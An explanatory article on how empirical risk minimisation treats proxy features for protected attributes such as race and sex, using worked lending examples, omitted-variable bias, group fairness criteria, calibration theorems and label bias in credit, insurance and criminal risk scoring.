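# How empirical risk minimisation treats morally loaded proxy features in training data

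## What are empirical risk minimisation and proxy features?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle behind most predictive models. It means choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average error on past examples. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use these models to make or inform decisions about people. The training data nearly always includes features, such as a postcode, first name or spending history, that carry information about race, sex or other characteristics that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. Researchers call these features proxies. Some proxies are open to moral objection, which raises the question of how ERM treats them, since it selects models only by their error.

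### The training rule

A lender wants to predict which applicants will default. It has records of *n* past borrowers. For borrower *i*, the features *xᵢ* are what the lender knew when the person applied: income, existing debts, postcode and years in the current job. The label *yᵢ* is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. A model *f* turns features into a prediction, here a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment.

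The loss, written ℓ, measures how wrong one prediction is. A common choice is the squared difference between score and label. If a borrower with a score of 0.9 repays, the loss is 0.01; if the same borrower defaults, it is 0.81. The lender also has to fix the set of candidate models, written *F*, before training starts. It might be every weighted sum of the features, or every decision tree up to a certain depth. ERM then picks

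$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

which is the candidate with the smallest mean loss over the *n* examples. Suppose there are three past borrowers, of whom the first two repaid and the third defaulted. A candidate that gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has a mean loss of about 0.09. A candidate that gives everyone 0.7 has a mean loss of about 0.22, so ERM prefers the 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 model.

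In statistics, "risk" means the expected loss on new cases drawn from the whole population. The lender cares about this risk but cannot compute it without data on the whole population, so it uses the average loss over past borrowers as an estimate. The estimate is called "empirical" because it comes from observed data.

### Protected attributes and the features that encode them

A protected attribute is a characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law or morality. For American lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the Act's rules, revised them in April 2026. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound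 credit scoring system may use only age from this list, and may not count old age against an applicant.

The lender can comply by deleting the columns for race and sex, which produces a group-blind model, one that does not receive the protected attributes when it makes predictions. But the remaining data can still reveal them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites a Wall Street Journal example in which a tracking network sorted visitors to a credit card company's website into 66 groups, using data such as their browsing history, location and shopping behaviour. The company used the groups to decide which cards to show them. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers towards worse credit offers, which a company can do without recording anyone's race.

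A proxy is a feature or combination of features that carries information about a protected attribute. If someone could recover the attribute from the remaining features after its column is deleted, the data contains a redundant encoding of it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that ignoring protected attributes, a policy known as "fairness through unawareness", is ineffective because of redundant encodings.

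A first name is not itself a protected attribute, but a model can in effect recover an applicant's gender from that feature alone and exploit any correlations with gender in the training data, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains.

Less obviously, many weak features can together reveal a person's group, which *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes as typical of rich datasets. If each of 25 yes-or-no features points to the right one of two equally large groups 60% of the time, and the features are independent of one another within each group, a majority vote over them identifies the right group about 85% of the time. With 101 such features, the figure is about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but a lender's file may hold hundreds of them. Statisticians sometimes combine features to infer group membership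 on purpose. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) uses as an example, predicts a person's race from just a surname and a location.

Being a proxy is therefore a matter of degree, which researchers can measure. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They measure the probability that this model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 if the features reveal nothing about the attribute and 1 if they reveal it completely. Because the score describes the whole feature set, it can be high even when no single column looks suspicious.

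### Proxy labels

The word "proxy" can also refer to the label. Often the outcome an organisation cares about is hard to measure, so it trains a model on something easier to measure. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, discusses a company that wants software to pick out good employees. Datasets don't directly record who is a good employee, so the company might use "rarely late" as the label. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label disadvantages them even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

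A proxy feature is an input that stands in for a protected attribute, and a proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Arrests are a proxy label for crime, and recorded diagnoses are a proxy label for illness. Ceccon and colleagues note that both can mismeasure some groups more than others, because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods and vulnerable patients have worse access to care. The lender also uses a proxy label if it counts anyone who misses three payments as a defaulter. Removing features does not fix a bad label, because the loss still compares every prediction with it.

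### Four group criteria on one table

Researchers check a model for fairness between groups mostly by counting people in each group. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the lender. The model gives each applicant a score of either 0.9 or 0.4, and the lender approves those with 0.9. Suppose also that the lender could find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, which it never does in reality.

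| | A, repay | A, default | B, repay | B, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9, approved | 72 | 8 | 36 | 4 |
| Score 0.4, refused | 8 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Demographic parity, or independence, requires equal rates of favourable decisions: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). Here the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so it violates the criterion. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving reliable applicants from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' repayment rates differ. In this example, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would violate the criterion by approving 80 people from group A and 60 from group B.

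Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among the people who would repay, so P(approved | repays, A) = P(approved | repays, B). The lender approves 72 of the 80 repayers in group A (90%) and 36 of the 60 in group B (60%), so the equal opportunity gap is 30 percentage points.

Separation, which Hardt and colleagues call equalised odds, is stricter. Among people with the same true outcome, the score must not depend on group. The lender must therefore approve repayers at the same rate in both groups, and do the same for defaulters. The approvals in the table fail both requirements. For example, the lender approves 40% of group A's defaulters and 10% of group B's.

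Group calibration requires people with a given score to repay at a rate equal to that score in every group: P(repays | score *s*, A) = P(repays | score *s*, B) = *s*. This criterion holds here. Among people with a score of 0.9, 90% repay in both group A (72 of 80) and group B (36 of 40). Among those with a score of 0.4, 40% repay in both groups.

It is no accident that the table satisfies calibration and fails separation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates. The core of it fits in a few lines. Let *p* be the share of a group that repays, *u* the average score of its repayers and *v* the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so

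$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v = p, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)\,v = p\,(1-u).$$

Separation requires *u* and *v* to be the same in both groups. But if *p* differs between the groups, the same *u* and *v* can satisfy the equation for both only when *v* = 0 and *u* = 1, meaning every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. In the table, *u* is 0.85 for group A and 0.70 for group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgement as well as software, and it explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its critics pointed out that Black defendants were more often wrongly labelled high-risk, while its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants,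 and both could be right.

### Different treatment and different outcomes

A lender treats groups differently if it uses group membership to decide, for instance by requiring a higher income from women than from men. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, a term that also covers intentional discrimination by other means. They call it disparate impact when a lender applies one rule to everybody and the rule disadvantages one group more, such as refusing all loans in certain postcodes. Under the usual test, given in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), disparate impact is unlawful if the practice has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

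Group-blind ERM avoids treating people differently based directly on their group, but it guarantees nothing about outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which the scoring rule has no access to a person's group but can still be biased between groups.

The distinction now matters a great deal for lenders in American law. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on credit. In a 2026 rule, the CFPB said that the credit statute does not allow them, reversing an interpretation from the 1970s. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It still forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. That wording would seem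 to allow a heavy weight on postcode that training produced without anyone intending it. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in October 2026 to undo the change.

Equal outcomes and equal treatment can also conflict. Suppose the lender in the table wants to close its equal opportunity gap using only the scores it has, without refusing anyone it now approves. It would have to approve 45 of the 60 low-scoring applicants from group B, chosen at random, while refusing every low-scoring applicant from group A. That would raise the approval rate for group B's repayers to 90%. But people with identical scores would get different decisions because of their group, and 27 of the 45 extra borrowers would default. In defending its rule, the CFPB cited a related worry that liability for outcomes may push lenders to consider the characteristics the law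 requires them to ignore.

### What makes a proxy morally loaded

Many features that correlate with a protected attribute are uncontroversial. A proxy is morally loaded when its use in a decision is open to moral objection, either because of what it reveals or because of how the correlation arose. Lenders have an obvious reason to consider salary, for example, but if employers have systematically underpaid women, a model that relies on salary carries the effect of that discrimination into credit decisions. *State of the Art in Fair ML* gives an example of aَproxy that is objectionable because of what it reveals: a photograph from which software can infer that someone is gay, when several countries criminalise homosexuality. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these objections should count against a given use, and how much.

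The ERM formula contains features, labels, a loss and a set of candidate models, but no term for where a feature came from or what else it reveals. If the lender renamed "postcode" and "existing debt" as "column 17" and "column 18", training would return the same model. A proxy's weight depends on the loss, the candidates and the data, so its moral standing affects that weight only if a person builds it into one of the three.

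The group criteria do not fill this gap either, because although they include group membership, they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't take into account what the individual features mean. They proved that two situations with different dependencies among the features, which people might well judge differently, can produce exactly the same joint statistics, so no criterion of this type can distinguish them.

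## What does minimising average error do with a proxy?

Deleting the column for a protected attribute changes the weights that ERM gives to the remaining features. If the attribute helps to predict the outcome, features that correlate with it take over part of its predictive value. For linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of features, the standard formula for omitted-variable bias gives the exact size of the change.

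### The omitted-variable formula

Let *A* be the protected attribute, equal to 1 for members of one group and 0 for everybody else, and let *P* be another feature. Suppose the outcome *y* follows

$$y = b_0 + b_1 P + \beta A + e$$

Here *b₁*, the feature's own effect, is how much *y* changes on average with one more unit of *P* among people in the same group. The attribute's effect, β, is the average difference in *y* between members and non-members who have the same *P*. The remainder *e* averages zero and doesn't correlate with *P* or the attribute. Neither effect has to be causal. For example, β could be positive because members more often have insecure jobs, which the lender doesn't record.

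With squared loss and plenty of data, a linear model that receives both columns learns the weights *b₁* and β. If the lender deletes *A*, the weight on *P* that minimises the average loss is the covariance of *P* and *y* divided by the variance of *P*. Substituting the equation for *y* gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)} = b_1 + \beta \, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P, A)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}$$

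The last fraction is the slope of *A* on *P*, which is how much the share of group members rises with each unit of *P*. So the feature's new weight is its own effect plus the attribute's effect times that slope. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, points out that the second term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. It disappears only if β is zero or *A* and *P* are uncorrelated.

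Žliobaitė illustrates this with an invented society where employers pay 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but pay immigrants 500 less. In a dataset of ten people, the natives average 6.6 years of education and the immigrants 4. A model given only education as an input recommends 602 plus 128 for each year of education, and the extra 28 arises because education is correlated with ethnicity in the data.

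Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on the comparison. The recommended salaries differ by 333 on average between natives and immigrants, which is more than the 260 that education alone would account for at 100 per year, but less than the 760 difference in the data. Natives with little schooling are among those who lose pay. One with a single year of education earned 1,100 and would get 730 under the model. Žliobaitė and *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) both propose training with the attribute and neutralising it afterwards.

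### Two groups and two districts

In a simplified version of the lender's case, the lender predicts default rather than repayment for two groups of 1,000 applicants across two districts. The default rate is 20% in group 1 and 10% in group 0. In group 1, 80% of applicants live in the north of the city, compared with 20% in group 0. District has no effect of its own on default, so each group's default rate is the same in both districts.

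| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Both groups | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (*P* = 1) | 800, of whom 160 default | 200, of whom 20 default | 1,000, of whom 180 default | 18% |
| South (*P* = 0) | 200, of whom 40 default | 800, of whom 80 default | 1,000, of whom 120 default | 12% |

A model that receives both columns gives group membership a weight of 0.10 and district a weight of 0. Without the group column, its best prediction is the average for each district, 18% in the north and 12% in the south, so district gets a weight of 0.06. The formula gives the same answer. The share of group 1 is 80% in the north and 20% in the south, so the slope is 0.6, and 0 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06.

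Using the district improves accuracy only slightly. Predicting 15% for everybody gives a mean squared loss of 0.1275, using the district lowers it to 0.1266, and using group membership would lower it to 0.1250. But ERM picks the candidate with the lowest loss however small the margin, so it uses the district even though this reduces the loss by only 0.0009.

After the deletion, the predictions average 16.8% for group 1 and 13.2% for group 0, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain. This remaining share, 36%, is the square of 0.6, which in this example is also the correlation between district and group. More generally, when the features in a linear model have no effects of their own, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in *A* that those features explain.

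Decisions can differ between groups far more than average predictions do. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 15%, it refuses everyone in the north, which is 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. It therefore refuses 200 members of group 0 whose risk is only 10% and lends to 200 members of group 1 in the south whose risk is 20%. If it had kept the group column and the same cutoff, it would have refused all of group 1 and none of group 0. Deleting the column narrows the difference in refusal rates from 100 percentage points to 60 because the lender misjudges members of group 0 in the north and members of group 1 in the south.

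### Rebuilding the attribute from many features

A real lender's data has many more columns than district alone. Take the weak yes-or-no features described earlier, each of which points to the right group 60% of the time, and suppose that none has an effect of its own. With one such feature, a linear model gives it a weight of 0.02, and the model's predictions reproduce 4% of the gap in default rates. With 25, each gets a weight of about 0.01, and the predictions reproduce 51% of the gap. With 101, each weight is 0.004, less than half a percentage point of predicted risk, but the predictions reproduce 81% of the gap. Someone who inspected the weights one at a time would find none large enough to report.

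Models that can do more than add features together can recover even more. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) notes that the language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant once you also know the country. Suppose the lender works in two countries with different main languages, and has equal numbers of customers in each combination of country and home language. If the immigrants are the customers who speak the other country's language, neither feature on its own correlates with immigrant status, but a decision tree that splits first on country and then on language identifies every immigrant. If immigrants default at 20% and others at 10%, a linear model predicts 15% for everyone, while the tree predicts 20% for immigrants and 10% for others.

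However, more flexible models don't use every proxy more heavily. Tschantz describes a dataset in which a protected attribute equals the product of two features and a third column holds a noisy copy of that product. A linear model may rely on the noisy column because it can't multiply. A model that can multiply computes the exact attribute from the other two features instead. An auditor who checked only the noisy column would see its weight fall and might think the flexible model had improved.

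For this reason, some detection methods look for combinations of inputs inside the trained model. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) presents an efficient algorithm that does this for linear models. The algorithm lets the auditor exempt one variable whose use is justified. The paper leaves exempting several at once to future work, a limitation that matters when a model takes many closely related inputs.

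None of this requires a training objective that targets group membership. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018) write in *On the Direction of Discrimination* that disparate impact can arise as an artefact of minimising loss when a protected attribute is useful for prediction and other features approximately reveal it. If the two groups in the lender's data defaulted at the same rate in each district, β would be zero, and identifying someone's group would not reduce the model's error, even if the other features revealed it perfectly.

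### Features that predict in their own right

The first term in the formula, *b₁*, matters as much as the second. Suppose a factory in the north has closed, and living there now adds 5 percentage points to a person's default risk regardless of group. The model gives district a weight of 0.05 if it has the group column and 0.11 if it doesn't. The lender would have a reason to use district even if it knew everyone's group, but more than half of the weight in the group-blind model comes from district's correlation with group.

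The two terms can also cancel. If living in the north lowered everyone's risk by 6 points, perhaps because a local credit union helps people who fall behind, the group-blind model would give district a weight of zero, even though district helps predict risk within both groups. A low weight is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is harmless.

Some features, at the other extreme, correlate with a protected attribute but get none of their weight from it. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele, used to predict sickle cell anaemia. The test result is associated with race, but it is so much more closely linked to the disease that calling it a proxy for race seems odd in this setting. Adding a race column would hardly change the weight on the test.

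Most disputed features lie somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues trained a group-blind model to predict rearrest within two years, using 5,278 records of Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the data to investigate COMPAS, the risk tool discussed earlier. The model's inputs were age, sex, the degree of the charge, the number of prior offences and the length of stay in custody. Its scores averaged 0.543 for Black defendants and 0.438 for white defendants.

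To trace the difference, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict race from the same features. They used both models to work out how the mix of features among Black defendants would have to change to close the gap in scores. The number of prior offences appeared to contribute to the disparity, but length of stay did not. Black defendants in the data had more priors on average, and priors strongly predicted rearrest. These results don't show how much of the weight on priors reflects their own effect and how much stands in for race. Separating the two requires a different kind of comparison, and whether rearrest is a fair label is a further question.

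### Comparing models with and without the attribute

The omitted-variable formula suggests a way to check how much of a feature's weight comes from group membership. An auditor trains one model without the protected attribute and another with it, then compares how much each relies on the feature. In the original district example, the weight falls from 0.06 to 0, so all of it came from group membership. With the factory closure, it falls from 0.11 to 0.05. If the weight barely changes, the feature is predictive for other reasons.

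American regulators used this test well before machine learning became common in lending. According to slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2010), Congress ordered a study of credit-based insurance scores in 2003 and specified an omitted-variable test. Insurers compute these scores from credit records to predict claims. In a 2007 report on car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that most of the scores' predictive power did not come from substituting for race or ethnicity. The scores also predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group.

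The figures are in another set of slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2007). Using the scores raised the predicted cost of claims by 10.0% on average for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. When the model also controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC called the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, the proxy effect.

A small proxy effect can coexist with a large disparity, and here most of the disparity remained after the controls. In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings about race. The statement also argued that other factors might explain the correlation between scores and claims. This second objection reflects a real limit of the test, which can detect substitution only for the attributes that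 the auditor adds to the second model.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) concluded that the characteristics in the Federal Reserve's own scoring model did not serve as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, although some were limited proxies for age and slightly lowered older people's scores. The researchers also estimated a model on non-Hispanic whites alone. This is another way to remove a proxy effect, because *A* doesn't vary within a single group, so no feature can gain weight by correlating with it. A lender that trained only on group 0 would find a 10% default rate in both districts and give district no weight. But features may predict differently in different groups, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the choice of base group could affect the conclusions. It chose non-Hispanic whites because no other group in its sample was large enough.

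Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, built a general framework around proxy effects in pricing and eligibility models. Insurance regulators have since become interested in a version that needs only a company's prices. The auditor regresses prices on a suspected proxy and other accepted risk factors, then adds the protected attribute and measures how much the proxy's coefficient changes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) connects this version to a draft rule that Colorado published in 2023 for testing life insurers' models.

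Huang and Hooker applied this to car insurance quotes from 34 companies across 923 Illinois zip codes for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. The suspected proxy was the average cost of claims in each zip code, and the protected attribute was whether at least half its residents were non-white. They flagged a company if the shift was statistically significant and larger than 10% of the original coefficient. Sixteen companies met both conditions, with shifts of 10.2% to 22.2%.

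The usual formula for the margin of error would have flagged none of them. It treats the two coefficients as independent, although both are estimated from the same prices and so move together. Huang and Hooker's correction shrinks the standard error of the shift by 92% on average, which makes all 34 shifts significant. They don't present the results as a verdict on any insurer. The claims data are several years older than the quotes and don't reflect each company's own losses, and the researchers chose the 10% threshold themselves.

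Testing prices is more practical than retraining a company's model, but it doesn't show why training gave a feature its weight. To find that out, an auditor needs the outcomes as well as the model's output. In the district example, the lender's predictions depend only on district. Regressing them on district gives a coefficient of 0.06, which doesn't change when group membership is added, because group explains nothing further about the predictions. The price-based test would therefore clear a feature even if its entire weight came from its correlation with group. The test detects price differences between groups that the suspected proxy doesn't account for.

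### Where the comparison breaks down

Both versions of the test require data on who belongs to which group. Companies often lack this data, partly because, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) observes, anti-discrimination rules often restrict its collection. Auditors then infer race from names and addresses, which can shrink or inflate the disparities they measure. In the district example, an auditor who guessed everyone's group from where they lived would produce a column identical to the district column, and no regression could separate the two.

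Strongly correlated features make proxies hard to identify even when the group data are perfect. Many training methods penalise large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so if two columns are identical and predict the outcome equally well, it gives each a weight of about 0.5, where either alone would get about 1. Tschantz points out that an auditor who starts with the first column will conclude that it is a proxy for the second, and one who starts with the second will conclude the reverse. Lasso regression, which penalises absolute values, is worse because it may give either column a weight of zero, and which one it drops can change unpredictably. The auditor then needs outside knowledge to decide which feature is the proxy.

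The answer also depends on the other columns in the data. If the lender started recording job security, and insecure jobs explained why group 1 defaults more often, β would fall to zero and the district would lose its weight in the group-blind model too. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016) argue in *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables* that fairness can be precisely defined only when all the relevant variables are observed, which they never are in practice.

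Adding more controls isn't a safe remedy either. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that an auditor who controls for a proxy will usually underestimate discrimination, because the control absorbs part of it. Zip code is the standard hard case. Someone who regards it as a proxy for race will leave it out of the controls, while someone who thinks it carries legitimate information will say that omitting it biases the estimate. Both can accept every number in the regression and still disagree about what the lender may consider, so the regression can't settle the question.

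### Why the scores tend to be calibrated

The with-and-without comparison looks at individual features. Other researchers study the scores as a whole and relate ERM to the group criteria. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that ERM tends to produce group calibration even when no constraint requires it, and that the same process moves scores away from separation and demographic parity.

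Their central quantity is excess risk, the difference between a model's expected loss and that of the best possible predictor, one that sees all the features and the protected attribute. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual outcome rate among people with the same score in the same group. The theorem limits this gap:

$$\text{calibration gap} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{\text{excess risk}}{\kappa}}$$

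The constant κ depends on the loss and measures how steeply it rises as predictions move away from the truth; for squared loss, it is 1. The same limit applies to a weaker property called sufficiency, which requires only that someone's group adds no information about the outcome once you know the score. The theorem holds for any score, however the lender obtained it, and is relevant to ERM because ERM is designed to achieve low risk.

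For squared loss, a short argument shows why the square root appears. Let *f* be the lender's score and *f\** the best possible prediction for the same person. The excess risk is the average of (*f* − *f\**)². Among people who share a score and a group, the actual default rate is the average of their *f\** values, so the calibration gap is at most the average distance between *f* and *f\**. That average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is the square root of the excess risk. This argument gives a tighter limit for calibration, without the factor of 4.

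In the district example, the group-blind model has a loss of 0.1266 and the best predictor has a loss of 0.1250, so the excess risk is 0.0016. The theorem limits the calibration gap to 4 × √0.0016 = 0.16, and the shorter argument limits it to 0.04. The actual gap is 0.032. Among applicants the model scores at 18%, the 800 in group 1 default at 20% and the 200 in group 0 default at 10%, so the model underestimates risk by 2 percentage points for group 1 and overestimates it by 8 for group 0.

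Liu and colleagues split excess risk for squared loss into three parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from a set of candidate models too simple to capture the pattern. The third comes from features that lack information about the protected attribute. In the district example, all 0.0016 belongs to the third part, so only features that reveal group membership better would reduce it, not more borrowers or a more flexible model.

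Deleting the attribute's column is ineffective because other features encode it, but this redundancy also lets a group-blind model be calibrated when the attribute matters for prediction. The table shows what happens in the example as the city becomes more segregated, from an even spread to 99% of group 1 in the north and 99% of group 0 in the south.

| Share of each group living in its main district | Weight on district | Excess risk | Calibration gap | Theorem's limit on that gap | Difference in mean prediction |
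|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0 points |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.0016 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 3.6 points |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 9.6 points |

With an even spread, everyone gets a prediction of 15%, which satisfies demographic parity but is badly calibrated for both groups. At 99%, the scores are almost perfectly calibrated, and nearly all of the 10-point gap returns.

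Liu and colleagues prove the general version of this trade-off. Let *Q* be the average distance between a group's outcome rate and the overall rate, which is 0.05 in the example. The average distance between a group's mean score and the overall mean score must be at least

$$Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{\text{excess risk}}{\kappa}}$$

The lower limit for separation is the same, except that *Q* is multiplied by the share of variation in outcomes that even the best predictor can't explain. If outcomes are perfectly predictable, that share is zero and the conflict with separation disappears. This result is consistent with the impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues, and adds a minimum size for the violation.

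These lower limits can be uninformative. In the original district example, 0.05 − 2 × 0.04 is negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out demographic parity, even though the scores violate it. The theorem starts to guarantee a violation once about 93% of each group lives in its main district. At 99%, the mean scores must be at least 0.03 from the overall mean, and the actual distance is 0.048.

The upper limit on the calibration gap is also looser for small groups. For a group that makes up a share *p* of the population, the limit is 2√(excess risk/(*p*κ)). With an excess risk of 0.0016, the limit is 0.11 for half the population and 0.8 for a group of 1%, and a limit of 0.8 guarantees almost nothing. The square root can't be improved in general. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which ERM's excess risk falls in proportion to 1/*n* with *n* training examples, but the calibration gap falls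 only in proportion to 1/√*n*, and no other learning method does substantially better.

### The experiments on income and reoffending

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. One was Adult, a standard benchmark with 14 demographic features for 48,842 people. They trained logistic regression, a linear model adapted to output probabilities, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing. When the model received gender and race, its scores were calibrated for both. When they removed the group column, calibration worsened only slightly, and the 95% confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The scores were also close to calibrated for groups defined by age, education, working hours, and race and gender combined.

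Overlapping intervals are fairly weak evidence that two rates are equal, particularly where few people have a given score. The changes in the gaps as the number of training examples grew are more convincing. The loss and the sufficiency gap fell together, and for race the sufficiency gap approached zero, but the separation gap did not shrink. Removing features or penalising large weights more heavily increased both the loss and the sufficiency gap. These comparisons are indirect, because computing excess risk from real data requires knowing the best possible predictor.

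The second dataset covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and has seven features for predicting whether they would reoffend within two years. It is about a sixth the size of Adult, and the results are noisier. For race, the sufficiency gap fell with more training data, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03 throughout.

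Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate fairness criterion only for someone who already expects unconstrained machine learning to be fair given enough data. A lender that shows its scores are calibrated has shown only what ordinary training tends to produce. A model can also be calibrated without being useful, since a score that assigns everyone their group's average is perfectly calibrated. In the district example, that score is also the best possible predictor, and a lender using it with a 15% cutoff would refuse every member of group 1, including the 80% who would have repaid.

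## What happens when the labels are biased too?

So far, the lender's records of who defaulted have been correct. Suppose instead that both groups truly default at 10% in both districts, but staff send group 0's accounts to debt collectors after three missed payments and group 1's after one. The lender records every account sent to collectors as a default. Of group 1's 1,000 borrowers, 100 really default and another 100 pay late but in full, so the lender records 200 defaults. This is label bias, a systematic error against one group in the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict.

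If the false defaults are spread evenly across group 1, the records match the earlier table exactly. ERM uses only the features and the recorded labels, so it returns the same model as before, which predicts 18% in the north and 12% in the south. The data don't show whether the difference between the groups is real. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) notes that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge.

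Checking calibration doesn't help, because the lender can only compare scores with its own records. A model that received the group column would be perfectly calibrated against those records, yet it would overestimate the risk of everyone in group 1 by 10 percentage points.

### More information can make predictions worse

In this version of the example, the models rank in opposite orders depending on which defaults count.

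| What the model receives | Loss on recorded defaults | Loss on true defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (15% for everyone) | 0.1275 | 0.0925 |
| District | 0.1266 | 0.0934 |
| Group membership | 0.1250 | 0.0950 |

ERM prefers the model at the bottom, which is the worst at predicting who will really default. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general condition for this kind of reversal. Let *X* be the features a model already has, *Y* the true outcome, and *Ŷ* the best prediction of the recorded outcome once the model also has one more feature. The steps of their proof give the change in squared error on the true outcome when the feature is added:

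$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y} \mid X)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first term is how much the new feature moves predictions among people who otherwise look the same. The second depends on whether those movements follow the true outcome. If they are unrelated to it or run opposite to it, the covariance is zero or negative and the feature makes predictions worse. In the lender's case, the variance is 0.0009 and the covariance is 0, so adding district raises the true loss by 0.0009, as much as it lowers the recorded loss. District would improve predictions of true default only if more than half of the recorded six-point difference between north and south were real.

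Label errors unrelated to the features don't cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if the recorded outcome is the true outcome plus independent noise, more information generally helps.

The main example is a risk score trained on arrests. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police there catch a larger share of offences, that person has probably committed fewer of them. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, living there predicts more future arrests but fewer future offences, so a model trained on arrests raises that person's score when it should lower it.

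Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used 25,918 real felony cases, with real rearrests as the recorded label and simulated offending as the truth. One model used age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. The model without location predicted offending better when the researchers assumed people arrested in those areas were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere. Including location improved predictions when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from real records which assumption is right, because the records contain arrests but not undetected crimes.

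### Adding errors on purpose

In most datasets nobody knows which labels are wrong, so Ceccon and colleagues introduced the errors themselves. They used five tabular datasets about people or communities and two datasets of medical images. They used one dataset, Adult, twice with different protected attributes, which gave eight pairs of dataset and attribute. The positive label was usually the better outcome for the person, such as a high income or no reoffending. For the medical images it meant that a condition was present, which should lead to treatment.

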